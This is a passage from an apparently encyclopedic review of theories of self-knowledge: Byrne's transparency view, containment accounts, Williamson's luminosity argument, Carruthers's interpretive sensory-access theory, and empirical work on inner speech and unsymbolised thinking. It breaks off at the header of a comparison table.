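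They also ask how people know that they have no view. Byrne proposes a further rule: if you are in a poor position to know whether p, believe that you don't believe it. For example, a man might conclude that he has no belief about whether it is raining in New Delhi because he is nowhere near there and hasn't seen the news. These facts are only evidence, and he could be wrong about them, so on this account he would know that he lacks a belief less securely than he knows his beliefs. Byrne accepts that result, but Conlan and colleagues find it implausible.

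### Wanting and intending

Byrne wants to extend the method to the whole mind. His rule for desire is roughly that if doing something is a desirable option, you should believe that you want to do it. When a person is deciding whether to go to a concert or stay at home and crochet, she thinks about the concert and the crochet, not about her desires.

But people often want things they consider undesirable, and fail to want things they consider desirable. A smoker may see nothing good about another cigarette and still be sure that she wants one. Byrne answers that the relevant sense of "desirable" is easy to miss, and that other facts, such as an intention to do something incompatible, can block the inference. Conlan and colleagues reply that the smoker easily understands the question "Do I want one?" It would be odd if she had to answer it by first answering a question that is easy to misunderstand.

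Robert Gordon's version of transparency avoids this problem because it drops the inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that someone choosing an ice cream considers the flavours and then *expresses* the resulting desire by saying "I want chocolate". Small children say "want banana" before they are likely to think of describing their own minds. The account also works for the smoker, who can express her craving without approving of it. But it explains how people come to say true things about their desires better than it explains how they know those things are true.

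Intention seems the least promising case, since it is hard to see what fact about the world could reveal it. Byrne suggests that people infer "I intend to go to the party" from "I will go to the party". But people foresee many things they don't intend. A student who has skipped the lectures may know that she will fail the exam, and a marathon runner knows that he will wear down his shoes. Byrne replies that people don't make the inference when they think their prediction rests on evidence, as the student and the runner do. This requires people to know what their predictions rest on, and Conlan and colleagues object that Byrne hasn't explained how they know that.

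### Seeing, blur and imagery

Dretske, whose work inspired the comparison with a petrol gauge, applied transparency to perception. He called reading such a gauge displaced perception, as is learning that the post has arrived by hearing the dog bark. Similarly, a woman learns that her experience represents a mug as blue by looking at the mug and seeing its colour.

He recognised two differences. If the dog didn't really bark, seeming to hear it is no evidence that the post has come, but if the mug isn't really blue, the woman is still right that she represents it as blue. She also needs a background belief that the dog barks at the post, but she doesn't seem to need a comparable belief about the mug.

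Byrne's account of seeing has to be more complicated than his account of belief. A person can't safely infer "I see a hawk" from "There is a hawk over there", because she might know about the hawk from its nest and a fluttering sound. So Byrne holds that vision supplies a special type of proposition, which people can normally come to believe only by seeing. On his view, a person infers that she sees a hawk from one of these propositions about the hawk. Conlan and colleagues object that she would have to distinguish visual propositions from others that describe the same scene, and they can't see how she could do this except by looking inward.

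Blurred vision is a well-known test case for transparency. When a woman takes off her glasses, the clock on the wall looks blurred, but she doesn't think the clock has become fuzzy. Ned Block, Amy Kind and A. D. Smith argue that blur is a feature of the experience that people can attend to directly, as are phosphenes, the small lights that appear when you press on your eyes. A defender of transparency can say that blurred vision just gives less information about where the clock's edges are, so the woman is still attending to the clock. That may be right, but the woman must also distinguish blurred vision from smudged numerals on the clock, which she can usually do at a glance.

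Mental images are even harder to explain, since someone who pictures a duck need not be attending to a real one. Kriegel used his example of imagined letters to make this point against displaced perception. Byrne replies that visualising has a degraded form of the same type of content as seeing, and that people infer from this content that they are imagining a duck. But they must believe the content to infer anything from it, so Byrne has to accept that people have harmless delusions about a world of shadowy objects. It seems more likely that they know what they are imagining in some other way.

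### Knowledge that comes free with seeing

Merlo (2025), in *Introspection as a (limiting) case of perception*, agrees with Byrne that people need no special faculty to know what they see, but denies that they infer it. In his example, someone lying on a beach looks at a clear sky. She knows that the sky is clear and that she *sees* that it is clear. Merlo thinks that both pieces of knowledge are perceptual and that she gains the second along with the first, without any further step.

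He calls this "perceptual free-riding" and explains it with a row of eggs. A woman who sees that the first egg is brown and the last is white can also tell that the first is darker, provided she has the concept of one thing being darker than another. She doesn't seem to infer this from the colours. If someone told her that the lighting was odd and the eggs weren't really brown and white, she could still reasonably judge that the first was darker. In the same way, if someone has the concept of seeing, and her experience justifies her in believing that the sky is clear, she is also justified in believing that she sees that it is clear.

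This explains why a tree can block a person's view of the sky, but nothing comparable can block her view of her own seeing. The same experience justifies both her belief about the sky and her belief that she sees it, so nothing can come between the two. Someone could still talk her out of the second belief, for instance by persuading her that her eyes weren't working.

The comparison with the eggs is imperfect. If one egg is brown and the other white, the first must be darker, but the sky can be clear without anyone looking at it. Merlo replies that a person looking at the eggs can also tell that they are spatially related to *her*, which doesn't follow from their colours either. The reply is fair, but it doesn't explain why an experience of the sky should justify any belief about seeing.

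Pain raises a separate problem. Perception can mislead us, but as the philosopher Saul Kripke argued, it is hard to see how a person could have exactly the evidence that a pain provides without being in pain. Merlo replies that some perceptual judgments are riskier than others. When we look at a glowing poker, judging that it is hot is riskier than judging that it is red, which is riskier than judging that it looks red. He suggests that "I am in pain" is at the end of this scale, where the risk is zero. He therefore calls introspection a *limiting* case of perception, as a point is a limiting case of a circle.

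Merlo admits that the account doesn't cover beliefs, desires or intentions, because no perception comes with them. It also seems not to cover imagery, since a person who pictures a duck doesn't thereby perceive anything that her self-knowledge could depend on. So his account works best for ordinary seeing and hearing, where Byrne's is weakest, but doesn't help with the other hard cases.

### Thoughts that contain what they are about

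People can also be right about a thought because their judgment about it contains it, as in Burge's account of Bob and the lakes of XYZ. Burge says the thought and the thought about it occur "in the same mental act". The judgment therefore doesn't depend on a detector that could malfunction, because the thought is not separate from it.

This infallibility is real but covers very little. Anyone who judges that he is thinking that water is wet must be right, because the judgment includes that thought. But he could be wrong that he *believes* it, since people can think things without believing them. He can also be wrong about what he was thinking a moment earlier, because that thought is not part of his present one. Burge later extended the idea to some judgments, such as "I judge, herewith, that there are physical entities". A person makes such a judgment true by making it, much as saying "I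 promise" makes a promise.

Sydney Shoemaker extended containment to far more of the mind, including pains and ordinary beliefs, by locating it in the brain. He distinguished a state's "core realisation", the fairly small region of activity most closely associated with it, from its "total realisation", which includes the wider network that makes it the state it is. He speculated that the total realisation of a pain might be part of the total realisation of believing that one is in pain. If so, nobody could have the belief without the pain, but they might still have the pain without the belief, because a part can exist without the whole.

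This is a hypothesis about the brain, so unlike Burge's claim, we cannot verify it just by thinking about it. Shoemaker gave no evidence from neuroscience for it. He would also need to explain the initiation victim who mistakes an ice cube for a hot poker. Either the victim really is in pain, or his false belief that he is has a different realisation from a true one.

Other philosophers have suggested that a judgment can contain an *experience*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes David Chalmers and Brie Gertler among them. In Chalmers's version, a woman tasting coffee attends to the taste and forms a concept partly made up of the taste itself. She then judges that her experience is like *this*. David Papineau compares such judgments to quotation. Just as we quote a word by putting the word itself between quotation marks, the woman's judgment has the form "the experience: ___",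 with the taste filling the blank.

Beliefs seem to be the wrong sort of thing to contain a taste. Many philosophers think they are made of concepts, or that they are dispositions to act and think in certain ways. Chalmers can answer that he has described a special type of concept, but if the taste is part of the judgment, the judgment must end when the taste fades. Chalmers accepts this, and concedes that such judgments are of limited use for talking or generalising. Papineau thinks people can re-create the experience in imagination and go on thinking about it, but the imagined experience might not match the original.

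### Feeling hungry and judging that one is hungry

In *Fact-Introspection, Thing-Introspection, and Inner Awareness*, Giustina and Kriegel (2017) explain why introspection might be infallible, but only in a narrow way. They distinguish introspecting a thing, such as one's hunger, from introspecting a fact, such as that one is hungry. If a man introspects a hunger that is mild, he is introspecting a mild hunger, whether or not he has noticed how strong it is. But he can introspect that he is hungry without introspecting that he is mildly hungry.

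Unlike introspecting a fact, introspecting a thing does not require concepts. Someone eating an oyster for the first time can attend to the taste without having any category for it. Someone who drinks from an Orangina can and gets chocolate milk may be too surprised to say what she is tasting, but she is still aware of the taste.

Giustina and Kriegel argue that introspective errors arise when people apply concepts to what they feel. A dental patient with a numbed tooth may think he feels a dull pain, then realise that it is only pressure. What he feels need not have changed, so they conclude that he was aware of the sensation all along but miscategorised it. They challenge critics to produce a case in which the awareness itself was at fault. In perception, a person may mistake a moth for a butterfly or hallucinate a butterfly where there is nothing, but as far as they can tell, introspection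 has no equivalent of hallucination.

They go on to argue that introspecting a thing is infallible, given three assumptions about consciousness:

- Every experience includes an awareness of itself.
- That awareness is part of the experience and not a separate mental state.
- The awareness determines what the experience is like.

On this view, introspection only redistributes attention. A man absorbed in a sunset might give 80 per cent of his attention to the sunset and 20 per cent to his experience of it. When he introspects, the proportions reverse. He can't be wrong about what his experience is like, because the way he is aware of it determines what it is like. Daniel Dennett made a similar point by comparison with fiction, saying that Arthur Conan Doyle could not have been wrong about the colour of Sherlock Holmes's easy chair.

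Many philosophers reject the three assumptions, which Giustina and Kriegel don't defend in that paper. In *The idols of inner-sense*, Kidd (2014) accepts that conscious states represent themselves but argues that people's awareness of their own experiences can still be illusory. He proposes that the capacity for this awareness can fail, but that when it works, the resulting awareness guarantees its own truth. A person with such a capacity would have authority about her experiences without being infallible.

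Even with all three assumptions, the person is no longer infallible once she classifies what she is aware of. She could mistake her hunger for a tickle. Giustina and Kriegel think that the judgment "this is like that", where both words point to the present experience, may be an exception. But nobody else can learn anything from such a judgment, and psychologists who ask people about their experiences want reports of hunger, pain and pressure. So this infallibility is compatible with all the evidence of errors in those reports.

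### Warming up over a morning

Even if some judgments about experience can't be false, people in the relevant state may not always be able to make them. In 1996 the British philosopher Timothy Williamson argued that they can't always do so. He calls a condition "luminous" if anyone who is in it is in a position to know that she is. This is weaker than self-intimation, since she need not form the judgment. Williamson thinks almost nothing is luminous, not even pain or feeling cold, which look like obvious examples.

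He imagines someone who feels freezing at dawn, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon. All morning she attends to whether she feels cold. Now divide the morning into milliseconds, of which there are 21.6 million between six o'clock and noon. She can't notice any change from one to the next. The argument then goes as follows:

1. At dawn she feels cold.
2. If feeling cold is luminous, then whenever she feels cold, she knows that she does, because she is paying attention.
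3. If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, then she still feels cold a millisecond later.
4. So if feeling cold is luminous and she feels cold at one moment, she also feels cold a millisecond later.
5. By repeating this step from dawn onwards, we reach the conclusion that she feels cold at noon.
6. But at noon she feels hot, so feeling cold is not luminous.

This resembles the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain at a time never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else. But Williamson's third step depends on the claim that a person knows something only if she isn't close to being wrong about it. He doesn't assume that a millisecond can never make the difference between feeling cold and not feeling cold. Suppose she is confident at one moment that she feels cold. A millisecond later she will be almost exactly as confident, on almost exactly the same basis. If she no longer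 felt cold by then, her later confidence would be misplaced, and her earlier confidence would not have been reliable enough for knowledge.

It follows that at the last moment when she feels cold, she can't know that she does. The same reasoning applies to any state that people can leave by imperceptible steps, including pain. But people may lack this knowledge only in borderline cases. The argument gives her no reason to doubt that she felt cold at dawn, so although it refutes the claim that people can *always* know such things, it doesn't show that they are often ignorant of them.

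Selim Berker replied in 2008 that the third step assumes that her feeling and her belief about it are separate, so that one might change slightly before the other. But feeling cold may be part of her belief that she feels cold, in which case the belief may end exactly when the feeling does. She would then never have the belief without the feeling, so she would never be close to error, however gradually she warmed up.

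Containment theories propose this type of connection, so anyone who accepts one has a reason to reject the third step. But the connection is most plausible when she thinks only that her experience is like *this*. When she thinks "I feel cold", she classifies her experience by comparing how she feels now with how she has felt at other times, and Giustina and Kriegel themselves allow that people can get classifications wrong.

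## Knowing one's thoughts through inner speech and imagery

Peter Carruthers gives inner speech the main role in how we know our own thoughts, while transparency and containment theories give it little. Carruthers thinks the woman at the sink, silently rehearsing her conversation with the landlord, finds out what she thinks by "hearing" herself, much as the landlord would find out if she said the same words over the phone.

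Carruthers defended this view in his 2011 book *The Opacity of Mind*. In a review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Byrne describes him as the heir of Gilbert Ryle, who argued in 1949 that people find out about themselves in much the same ways as they find out about others. Ryle allowed that people also learn their thoughts from their "silent soliloquy", which avoids the absurd result that a man must watch his own behaviour to know that he is thinking about the weather. Carruthers agrees, and uses cognitive science to explain how this might work.

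### From "I'll go" to "I have decided to go"

Carruthers's interpretive sensory-access theory, presented in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive...*, says that people use a single mindreading system to work out both their own attitudes and those of others. This system cannot directly access beliefs or decisions, so it has to work from sensory information, which includes inner speech and mental images as well as sights and sounds. When a person attends to any of these, the brain "broadcasts" it, making it available at once to many systems, including those for memory, emotion, planning and mindreading.

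Suppose a man opens an invitation to his cousin's wedding, and the sentence "I'll go" runs through his head. On Carruthers's theory, he gets from the sentence to knowledge of a decision roughly as follows:

1. Processes that he is unaware of produce the sentence in inner speech.
2. He attends to it, so his brain broadcasts it, along with the sight of the invitation in his hand.
3. His language system works out what the words mean, as it would if someone else had said them.
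4. His mindreading system works out what attitude they express. "I'll go" might be a decision, a prediction or a rehearsal of what to tell his aunt. Its firm tone, and the fact that he has just checked his calendar, favour a decision.
5. The mindreading system produces the judgment "I have decided to go."

The man notices the sentence and the judgment but not the interpretation in between, so he seems simply to know what he has decided.

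If he had said "I'll go" aloud, his wife would have interpreted it in much the same way, but she might have wondered whether he meant it. Carruthers thinks the mindreading system rechecks its interpretations of other people when the evidence is mixed, because they can be insincere, but rarely does so in a person's own case. He suggests that the system contains two rules of thumb: anyone who thinks he is in a mental state is in it, and anyone who thinks he isn't in it is not. These rules are useful shortcuts for understanding other people. When a man applies them to himself, they leave no room for doubt, so he accepts the first interpretation without noticing that he has interpreted anything.

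According to Carruthers, the theory implies that the man's silent sentence, though conscious, is not his decision. A decision should settle what he will do, but the sentence leads him to go to the wedding only if something else is also true of him, perhaps that he believes he has decided and likes to stick to his decisions. The real decision must therefore be unconscious. Carruthers applies similar reasoning to judgments and concludes that there are hardly any kinds of conscious attitude.

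Another consequence is that people know their thoughts through the senses they already have. Inner speech draws on hearing and mental pictures draw on sight, and no additional sense detects the thoughts behind them. This would explain why nobody has found an organ of introspection, and why noticing a thought has no feel beyond that of the inner voice or picture.

### Byrne's objections

Byrne admires the theory but thinks Carruthers slightly exaggerates in saying that people's access to their own minds is no different in principle from their access to other minds, since nobody else can hear a person's inner speech. Carruthers also makes an exception for perceptions, mental images and some feelings, such as current feelings of wanting or liking, which he thinks people know about without interpretation. A large part of the mind is therefore not opaque, so Byrne finds the book's title, *The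 Opacity of Mind*, a little misleading.

He also points out that the theory rules out infallibility but allows a good deal of privileged access, because a person may have much more evidence about herself than others do. Carruthers agrees that she often has more evidence but says this doesn't always make her more reliable.

Byrne's more serious objection concerns the exceptions. Carruthers says that the mindreading system must have access to vision, since it needs visual information to interpret a smile. On his view, when someone sees a red tomato, the system can therefore produce the judgment "I am seeing a red tomato." Byrne replies that "access to vision" is ambiguous. The mindreading system certainly receives the visual information that a red tomato is there, as do many other systems. But this information is about the tomato, not the person's seeing it. So we have no reason yet to think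 that the mindreading system is the one that produces self-knowledge of perception.

Carruthers rejects Byrne's account of belief, in which a person reasons "Whales are mammals, so I believe that whales are mammals." He asks what happens when she asks herself whether whales are mammals. If the answer comes as a sentence in inner speech, she is merely expressing her belief. If it comes as a silent judgment, something must detect that judgment and pass it to the system that applies Byrne's rule, and this detector would be an inner sense. Byrne answers that reasoning never needs such a detector. Someone who infers from a kettle's whistling that the water is boiling doesn't first have to detect her belief that the kettle is whistling. This seems right, so Byrne's method doesn't need an inner sense, but it is still an open question whether people use his method or Carruthers's.

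A philosopher who commented on Carruthers's essay raised a different problem. When the sentence "University fees should not be raised" runs through a woman's head, it is evidence of what she believes only if her inner speech usually matches her beliefs. To check this, she would apparently need some other way of knowing her beliefs. But the same argument would show that we cannot learn what other people believe from what they say, because we have not checked their speech directly against their beliefs either. If we can understand other people without such a check, a person can presumably understand herself without one.

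### Children and the box of pencils

If people use the same system to understand their own minds and other people's, children should learn to ascribe a given type of mental state to themselves and to others at about the same age. If they also have an inner detector, we might expect them to learn to do this for themselves first.

Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington tested this in a 1988 study. They showed children a sweet box that turned out to contain pencils, then closed it. They asked each child what another child who hadn't looked inside would think was in it, and what she herself had thought before she looked. Older children said "sweets" to both questions, but many three-year-olds said "pencils" to both, although they had expected sweets only a minute or two earlier. When the experimenters put an apple in a toy house and then swapped it for a doll, most of the children could say what had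 been there first, so poor memory for the past doesn't explain the mistake.

Gopnik concluded that children work out their own beliefs with the same developing theory of mind that they use to work out other people's. She compared the adult's feeling of direct access to that of a chess expert, who seems simply to see that a position is strong but relies on years of learning. Later studies have supported the basic finding. *The Interpretive-Sensory Access Theory of Self-Knowledge* (Rimkevičius, 2020) cites a 2001 review that concluded that children can report their own false beliefs and other people's from about the age of four.

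This is good evidence that children have no special access to their *past* false beliefs, but weaker evidence about current ones. By the time the child hears the question, she believes that the box contains pencils. Nichols and Stich can accept Gopnik's result because their proposed Monitoring Mechanism would copy that belief, not the one she has just given up.

Nichols and Stich also cited experiments in which young children did better on questions about their own knowledge, pretence or visual perspective than on questions about someone else's. Carruthers replies that the questions were not equally hard. In the experiments on knowledge and perspective, children could probably remember what they had seen themselves but had to infer what the other person had seen. The results on pretence came from two separate experiments not designed for comparison.

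Carruthers thinks that infants recognise other people's false beliefs by about eighteen months, based on tests that don't require speech, but that children don't recognise their own until they are four. Some attempts to repeat the infant studies have failed. If the studies are sound, children understand other people's false beliefs well before they can report their own. This conflicts with his theory's prediction that the two abilities develop together, unless the spoken tests are simply harder, but it doesn't support an inner detector either.

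### The essay on tuition fees

Nichols, Stich and Goldman accept that people sometimes interpret themselves and sometimes use a more direct method. Carruthers objects that they haven't said when people use each method. He cites studies in which people confabulate reasons for their choices, but he emphasizes experiments about attitudes, where direct access ought to work if it works anywhere.

In a typical experiment, students who oppose a rise in tuition fees write an essay in favour of one. The experimenter leads some to think they have little choice, and has others sign a statement that they are taking part freely. On a questionnaire afterwards, those who think they chose freely report much weaker opposition than before, or even support for the rise, while the others report no change. The arguments in the two sets of essays are usually equally good, so the students have not simply persuaded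 themselves.

Carruthers attributes the result to self-interpretation. The student's mindreading system registers that she has freely done something bad, which makes her uncomfortable. On the questionnaire, she tries out possible answers and picks the one that feels best. Hearing herself say that she doesn't much mind the rise makes the essay seem harmless, and the discomfort goes away. If the first question is about how important the issue is, she plays down its importance instead, and then reports that she opposes the rise as strongly as ever.

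He argues that direct access would have prevented this. A question about fees should bring the student's real belief to mind. If she were aware of it, she would know her answer was false, and lying should make her feel worse.

Perhaps the student really changes her mind. Carruthers thinks this unlikely, because her attitude doesn't shift until someone gives her a chance to express it, and he sees no plausible way for a question about a belief to produce a new one. But transparency theories describe how this could happen. Richard Moran thinks people often answer the question "What do you believe?" by considering the matter afresh, and a student who feels guilty about her essay might do so in a biased way. Her report would then be true of the belief she had just formed. The experiments show that reports of attitudes can be poor guides to what people thought earlier, even about issues that matter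 to them. They are less decisive about whether a person can directly know what she thinks when she answers.

### The patient with two disobedient hands

Intentions are possible exceptions to the theory, because people often seem to know what they intend without saying anything to themselves. Carruthers can allow for this, because a woman who finds herself halfway up the stairs with a towel can infer her intention from her behaviour and surroundings, without silently saying "I'm going to have a bath."

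Peters (2014), in *Interpretive sensory-access theory and conscious intentions*, presents a clinical case that is harder to explain. As Rimkevičius describes it, the patient made inappropriate movements with both hands, denied intending those of the left hand, a condition known as anarchic hand syndrome, but said that those of the right hand were intentional. If the patient's mindreading system was working, it should have interpreted both hands' movements the same way, since both hands were visibly doing things that people do on purpose. If it was damaged, it is unclear how the patient was correct about the right hand.

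Rimkevičius concedes that this is difficult but argues that it is no easier for a theory with an inner detector. If the detector was broken, the patient should not have known about intentions to move the right hand either, and if mindreading took over for that hand, it should have done so for the left. A defender of detection might reply that the patient had no intention to move the left hand, so the denial was correct. But then the case would count less against Carruthers than Peters supposes, because Carruthers's theory would only have to explain why the patient did not wrongly infer such an intention. The evidence also comes from a single patient with an unusual combination of symptoms.

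Carruthers's positive evidence about decisions has weaknesses too. He relied heavily on two experiments from the 1990s that seemed to show people believing they had made decisions they hadn't, and several critics, including Peters, have criticized the methods. Rimkevičius thinks later studies are stronger. In some, people deny having made a decision they did make, and in others they accept a different choice from the one they made as their own. Nobody has shown as convincingly that people report a decision when they have made none.

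### Inner speech and the hearing system

If people know their thoughts partly by "hearing" inner speech, then inner speech should involve the brain systems used for hearing. This is hard to measure because inner speech produces no clear response of its own in an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. In *Neurophysiological evidence of efference copies to inner speech*, Whitford, Jack and colleagues (2017) instead measured how inner speech affects the response to a real sound.

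The researchers measured the N1, a dip in the EEG that follows the start of a sound and is larger for loud sounds than for soft ones. The N1 is smaller when people hear themselves speak than when they listen to a recording of the same words. The standard explanation is that the brain copies the command it sends to the muscles of the mouth and throat, uses this "efference copy" to predict the sound, and responds less to what it has predicted. The researchers wanted to know whether the brain does the same when the mouth doesn't move.

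Forty-two people watched a line move across a screen for 3.75 seconds until it met another line. At that moment they silently said either "ba" or "bi", imagining the mouth movements without making them, while a man's voice in their headphones said "ba" or "bi". They could not predict which syllable they would hear. In other blocks of trials they only listened.

When the inner and outer syllables matched, the N1 was about one microvolt smaller than when they differed (p = 0.015) or when the participants only listened (p = 0.008). Both differences were modest, at about 0.4 standard deviations. Silently saying a syllable that didn't match made no detectable difference compared with listening (p = 0.80). So inner speech seems to have carried a prediction about which sound was coming, and didn't just distract people from the sound.

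The comparison between matching and differing syllables is more trustworthy than the comparison with passive listening, because participants were doing exactly the same thing whether the syllables matched or differed. When Whitford and colleagues had 30 people say the syllables softly aloud, matching syllables again produced a smaller N1 than differing ones, but passive listening produced the smallest of all. The researchers suggest that hearing a different and much louder voice while speaking caused an error signal, which inner speech may be too sketchy to produce.

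Other scientists have doubted whether such studies measure inner speech at all. *A new comparator account of auditory verbal hallucinations* argued that earlier EEG experiments did not support the usual account of how the brain predicts inner speech. After the 2017 study, Patel proposed that preparing to say "ba" merely leads people to expect "ba", and that this expectation shrinks the response. Whitford, Godwin and colleagues (2026) tested this on 70 people in *Exploring the Mechanisms Underlying the Phenomenon of Inner Speaking-Induced Suppression*. Participants had to remember a syllable shown on a screen but were not told to say it silently. The N1 was no smaller when the sound matched the syllable they had seen. This rules out the simplest version of Patel's proposal but not every version, because reading a syllable may create a weaker expectation than preparing to say one.

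*Gamma and Theta/Alpha-Band Oscillations in the Electroencephalogram* reports a near-perfect replication of the original finding. In another experiment by the same group, the effect disappeared when the sound came a few hundred milliseconds before or after the inner syllable, as one would expect if the prediction were precisely timed.

Whitford, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Corollary Discharge Dysfunction to Inner Speech*, used the method to test an old idea about schizophrenia, that some people who hear voices mistake their own inner speech for someone else's. They compared 55 patients who currently heard voices, 44 who currently did not, and 43 healthy people, in Sydney and Hong Kong. The healthy group showed the usual pattern. In the patients who heard voices it was reversed, and a matching inner syllable made the N1 larger than a differing one (p = 0.016) or none at all (p = 0.004).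 Their brains seemed to treat a sound as more noticeable when they were silently producing it.

The researchers expected the patients who heard voices to show no suppression, but found an enhanced response instead. They expected the other patients to respond like healthy people, but in that group the N1 was smallest when the syllables differed. Across all patients, those with worse hallucinations tended to show less suppression, though the correlation was weak (−0.22). The patients who heard voices were also taking more antipsychotic medication on average, although dosage did not correlate significantly with the amount of suppression. The study supports a link between hearing voices and an abnormality in inner speech, but it doesn't show that one causes the other.

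Silent speech affects the brain's response to sound in a way that depends on what the person is saying. This fits Carruthers's theory, because we should expect it if inner speech has sensory content that the mindreading system could use. But the syllable "ba" doesn't express a belief or a decision, so these experiments cannot show how people identify the attitude behind a silent sentence. Nichols and Stich could accept all the results and still say that a person detects the attitude directly.

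Inner speech produced on instruction may also differ from spontaneous inner speech. *Exploring the Ecological Validity of Thinking on Demand* (Hurlburt, Alderson-Day and colleagues, 2016) compared the two in a brain scanner and found that they had opposite effects in Heschl's gyrus, a region that processes sound. This is a reason for caution about applying results from experiments with timed syllables to sentences that come to mind unprompted.

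### Thoughts without words or pictures

Carruthers's theory predicts that people attribute thoughts to themselves only when they have some sensory cue. Psychologists debated a closely related question more than a century ago.

In the early 1900s, researchers at the University of Würzburg asked trained observers to do small mental tasks and then describe everything that had gone through their minds. In one study by Karl Marbe, the observers lifted two weights and said which was heavier. They reported sensations and images, but none that amounted to the judgment itself. Karl Bühler later asked people to think about difficult questions, and they described grasping an answer before any words or pictures came to them. The Würzburg psychologists concluded that some thoughts are "imageless", meaning they have no sensory component.

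Edward Titchener, at Cornell, disagreed. His own observers found faint images and bodily sensations in their thinking, and he claimed that even the abstract idea of meaning came to him as a picture of the blue-grey tip of a sort of scoop. He suspected that the Würzburg observers had missed such details, or had described what they were thinking about instead of the experience of thinking it. They could just as easily reply that he had found images because he was looking for them. According to Sackur, both sides agreed that the question was empirical, but they had only introspection to settle it with. The stalemate helped persuade psychologists that a science needs data that other people can check, and by the 1920s they had largely given up introspection as their main method.

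The American psychologist Russell Hurlburt revived the question with a method called Descriptive Experience Sampling. A participant carries a beeper that goes off at random times during the day. She notes what she was experiencing in the last moment before the beep, and later describes it to an interviewer, who discourages her from generalising about how she usually thinks. The method relies on introspection, as the Würzburg studies did, but it asks about a brief moment of ordinary life that nobody chose in advance.

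In 2008 Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt published results from 30 students, who reported mental images in 34 per cent of their samples, inner speech in 26 per cent and what Hurlburt calls *unsymbolised thinking* in 22 per cent. Unsymbolised thinking is having a definite thought without being aware of any words, images or other symbols that convey it. A single moment may contain more than one of these experiences.

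The figure for inner speech is lower than many people would guess, and it depends on the method. *Inner Speech*, a review of the psychological research, reports that an earlier study found "interior monologue" in about three quarters of samples when students filled in a short questionnaire after each beep. Hurlburt thinks people overestimate inner speech when they answer from their general beliefs about how they think, but his interviews may also lead people to discount it. Without an independent measure of inner speech in daily life, we can't know which number is closer to the truth.

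In *Unsymbolized thinking*, Hurlburt and Akhter (2008) give an example of a thought that occurs without any experience of words or images. One of Hurlburt's participants, whom he calls Abigail, was wondering whether her friend Julio would pick her up that afternoon in his truck or his car. A critic suggested that people who report such thoughts may know only what they are thinking *about*. In a reply, *Unsymbolized thinking is a clearly defined phenomenon*, Hurlburt and Akhter insist that Abigail knew precisely what she was wondering, not merely that she was thinking about the truck.

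If Abigail is right, she seems to have known her thought without any of the evidence Carruthers says she needs. He offers several replies, which Rimkevičius summarises. Sensory cues may have occurred just before or after the moment she was asked to describe. The beep may have erased her memory of them, much as a loud noise can mask a quieter one, or they may have been too brief or fragmentary for her to remember. Finally, the reports are inconsistent, since some people never mention unsymbolised thinking, others do so only rarely, and some later take their reports back.

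The mindreading system can also use a person's situation. If Abigail had been standing at a window and looking down the road, even a stranger might have guessed that she was wondering about her lift, but could hardly have guessed that she was comparing the truck with the car. To explain how she knew a thought this specific, Carruthers has to appeal to cues that she failed to report.

This is close to what Titchener said about the Würzburg observers, and it has the same drawback. If any missing cue can be explained by poor memory, beeper studies can never count against the theory. The point about inconsistency is also weaker than it looks, because people differ greatly in how often they report images too, and few psychologists conclude that images don't exist.

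Hurlburt doesn't think his findings refute Carruthers. In *Unsymbolized Thinking, Sensory Awareness, and Mindreading*, Hurlburt (2009) says that unsymbolised thinking may have sensory aspects that aren't symbols, such as a slight feeling of pressure that doesn't stand for anything. He even thinks his method somewhat supports the view that people interpret their own attitudes. But Abigail could not learn from a vague bodily feeling that she was wondering about a truck, so if this is her only cue, she still needs another source for the content of her thought.

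Georges Rey, who defends a modest form of introspection, suggested studying people who have very little to interpret, such as those meditating quietly. If they can still say what they are thinking, they presumably have some access to their thoughts that isn't sensory. In a pilot study, people resting in a scanner reported about as much sensory experience as people usually do, and an expert meditator in an earlier case study reported more, but Rimkevičius points out that both samples were very small. People can also have mental images without sights and sounds around them, so meditation may not isolate the cases Rey needs.

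### Does thinking have a feel of its own?

Philosophers now discuss much the same issue under the name *cognitive phenomenology*. They ask whether there is something it is like to think a thought, beyond any inner speech, images and feelings that come with it. In Galen Strawson's well-known example, a Frenchman and an Englishman who knows no French listen to a news broadcast in French. They hear the same sounds, but their experiences seem very different, and Strawson thought the difference lay in the experience of understanding.

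Sceptics reply that the sounds don't seem the same to the two men. The Frenchman hears separate words where the Englishman hears a continuous stream, and the news may also call up pictures or make him anxious. Examples in which two people differ only in what they understand are hard to design, because understanding a sentence quickly changes what a person notices and feels.

The philosophers in this debate have far more practice at describing their experience than Hurlburt's students, but they agree with each other no more than the students do. Some deny that thinking has a character of its own, and those who accept that it does disagree about which thoughts have this character and how finely it distinguishes one thought from another. Rimkevičius adds that published opinions may exaggerate the support for such a character, since people who think they have found something are more likely to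 write about it than people who have found nothing.

Vicente and Martínez-Manrique suggest in *The Nature of Unsymbolized Thinking* that an unsymbolised thought is an act of inner speech that stops early. A speaker has to decide what to say before deciding how it will sound, so if she stops after the first step, she may be aware of the content without any words. This explanation might suit both sides, since it would account for Abigail's thought being as definite as a sentence and would also relate it to inner speech, as Carruthers would like. But if she was aware of the content before it had any sound, she did not learn of it by "hearing" anything.

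A distinctive experience of thinking would therefore be a problem for the sensory half of Carruthers's theory, but not necessarily for the interpretive half. Suppose the man with the wedding invitation had been aware of the thought that he would go, with no sentence running through his head. He would still have had to tell whether the thought was a decision, a prediction or a daydream, and he might have done so by interpreting it in light of the calendar and the invitation in his hand.

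## Whether self-awareness can fail on its own

Suppose a stroke damaged the system that lets the man with the wedding invitation know what he has decided. If he uses the same system to understand his wife, he should now have trouble understanding her too. If he has a separate detector for his own decisions, he might lose track of them and still understand her as well as before, just as people can go blind and keep their hearing.

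Nichols and Stich think a person could lose awareness of her own thoughts and still understand other people's, because the Monitoring Mechanism they propose is separate from the system for mindreading. They also expect the reverse, in which a person understands herself but not others. Carruthers thinks one system is responsible for both abilities, so they should fail together.

Goldman thinks people understand others largely by simulation, which means imagining themselves in the other person's position, letting their own decision-making run, and detecting the result. He therefore predicts that someone with a poor imagination might understand others poorly but still know her own mind well. If she became worse at detecting her own mental states, she would also become worse at understanding others, because simulation depends on that ability.

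In *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* (2020), Nicholson, Williams and colleagues worked out what these views imply for two tests. One involves autistic people, who on average find mindreading difficult. In the other, people without autism judge themselves while doing a mindreading task. If both activities draw on the same limited resource, the mindreading task should make the self-judgements worse.

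| View | Autistic people judging themselves | Judging oneself while reading someone else |
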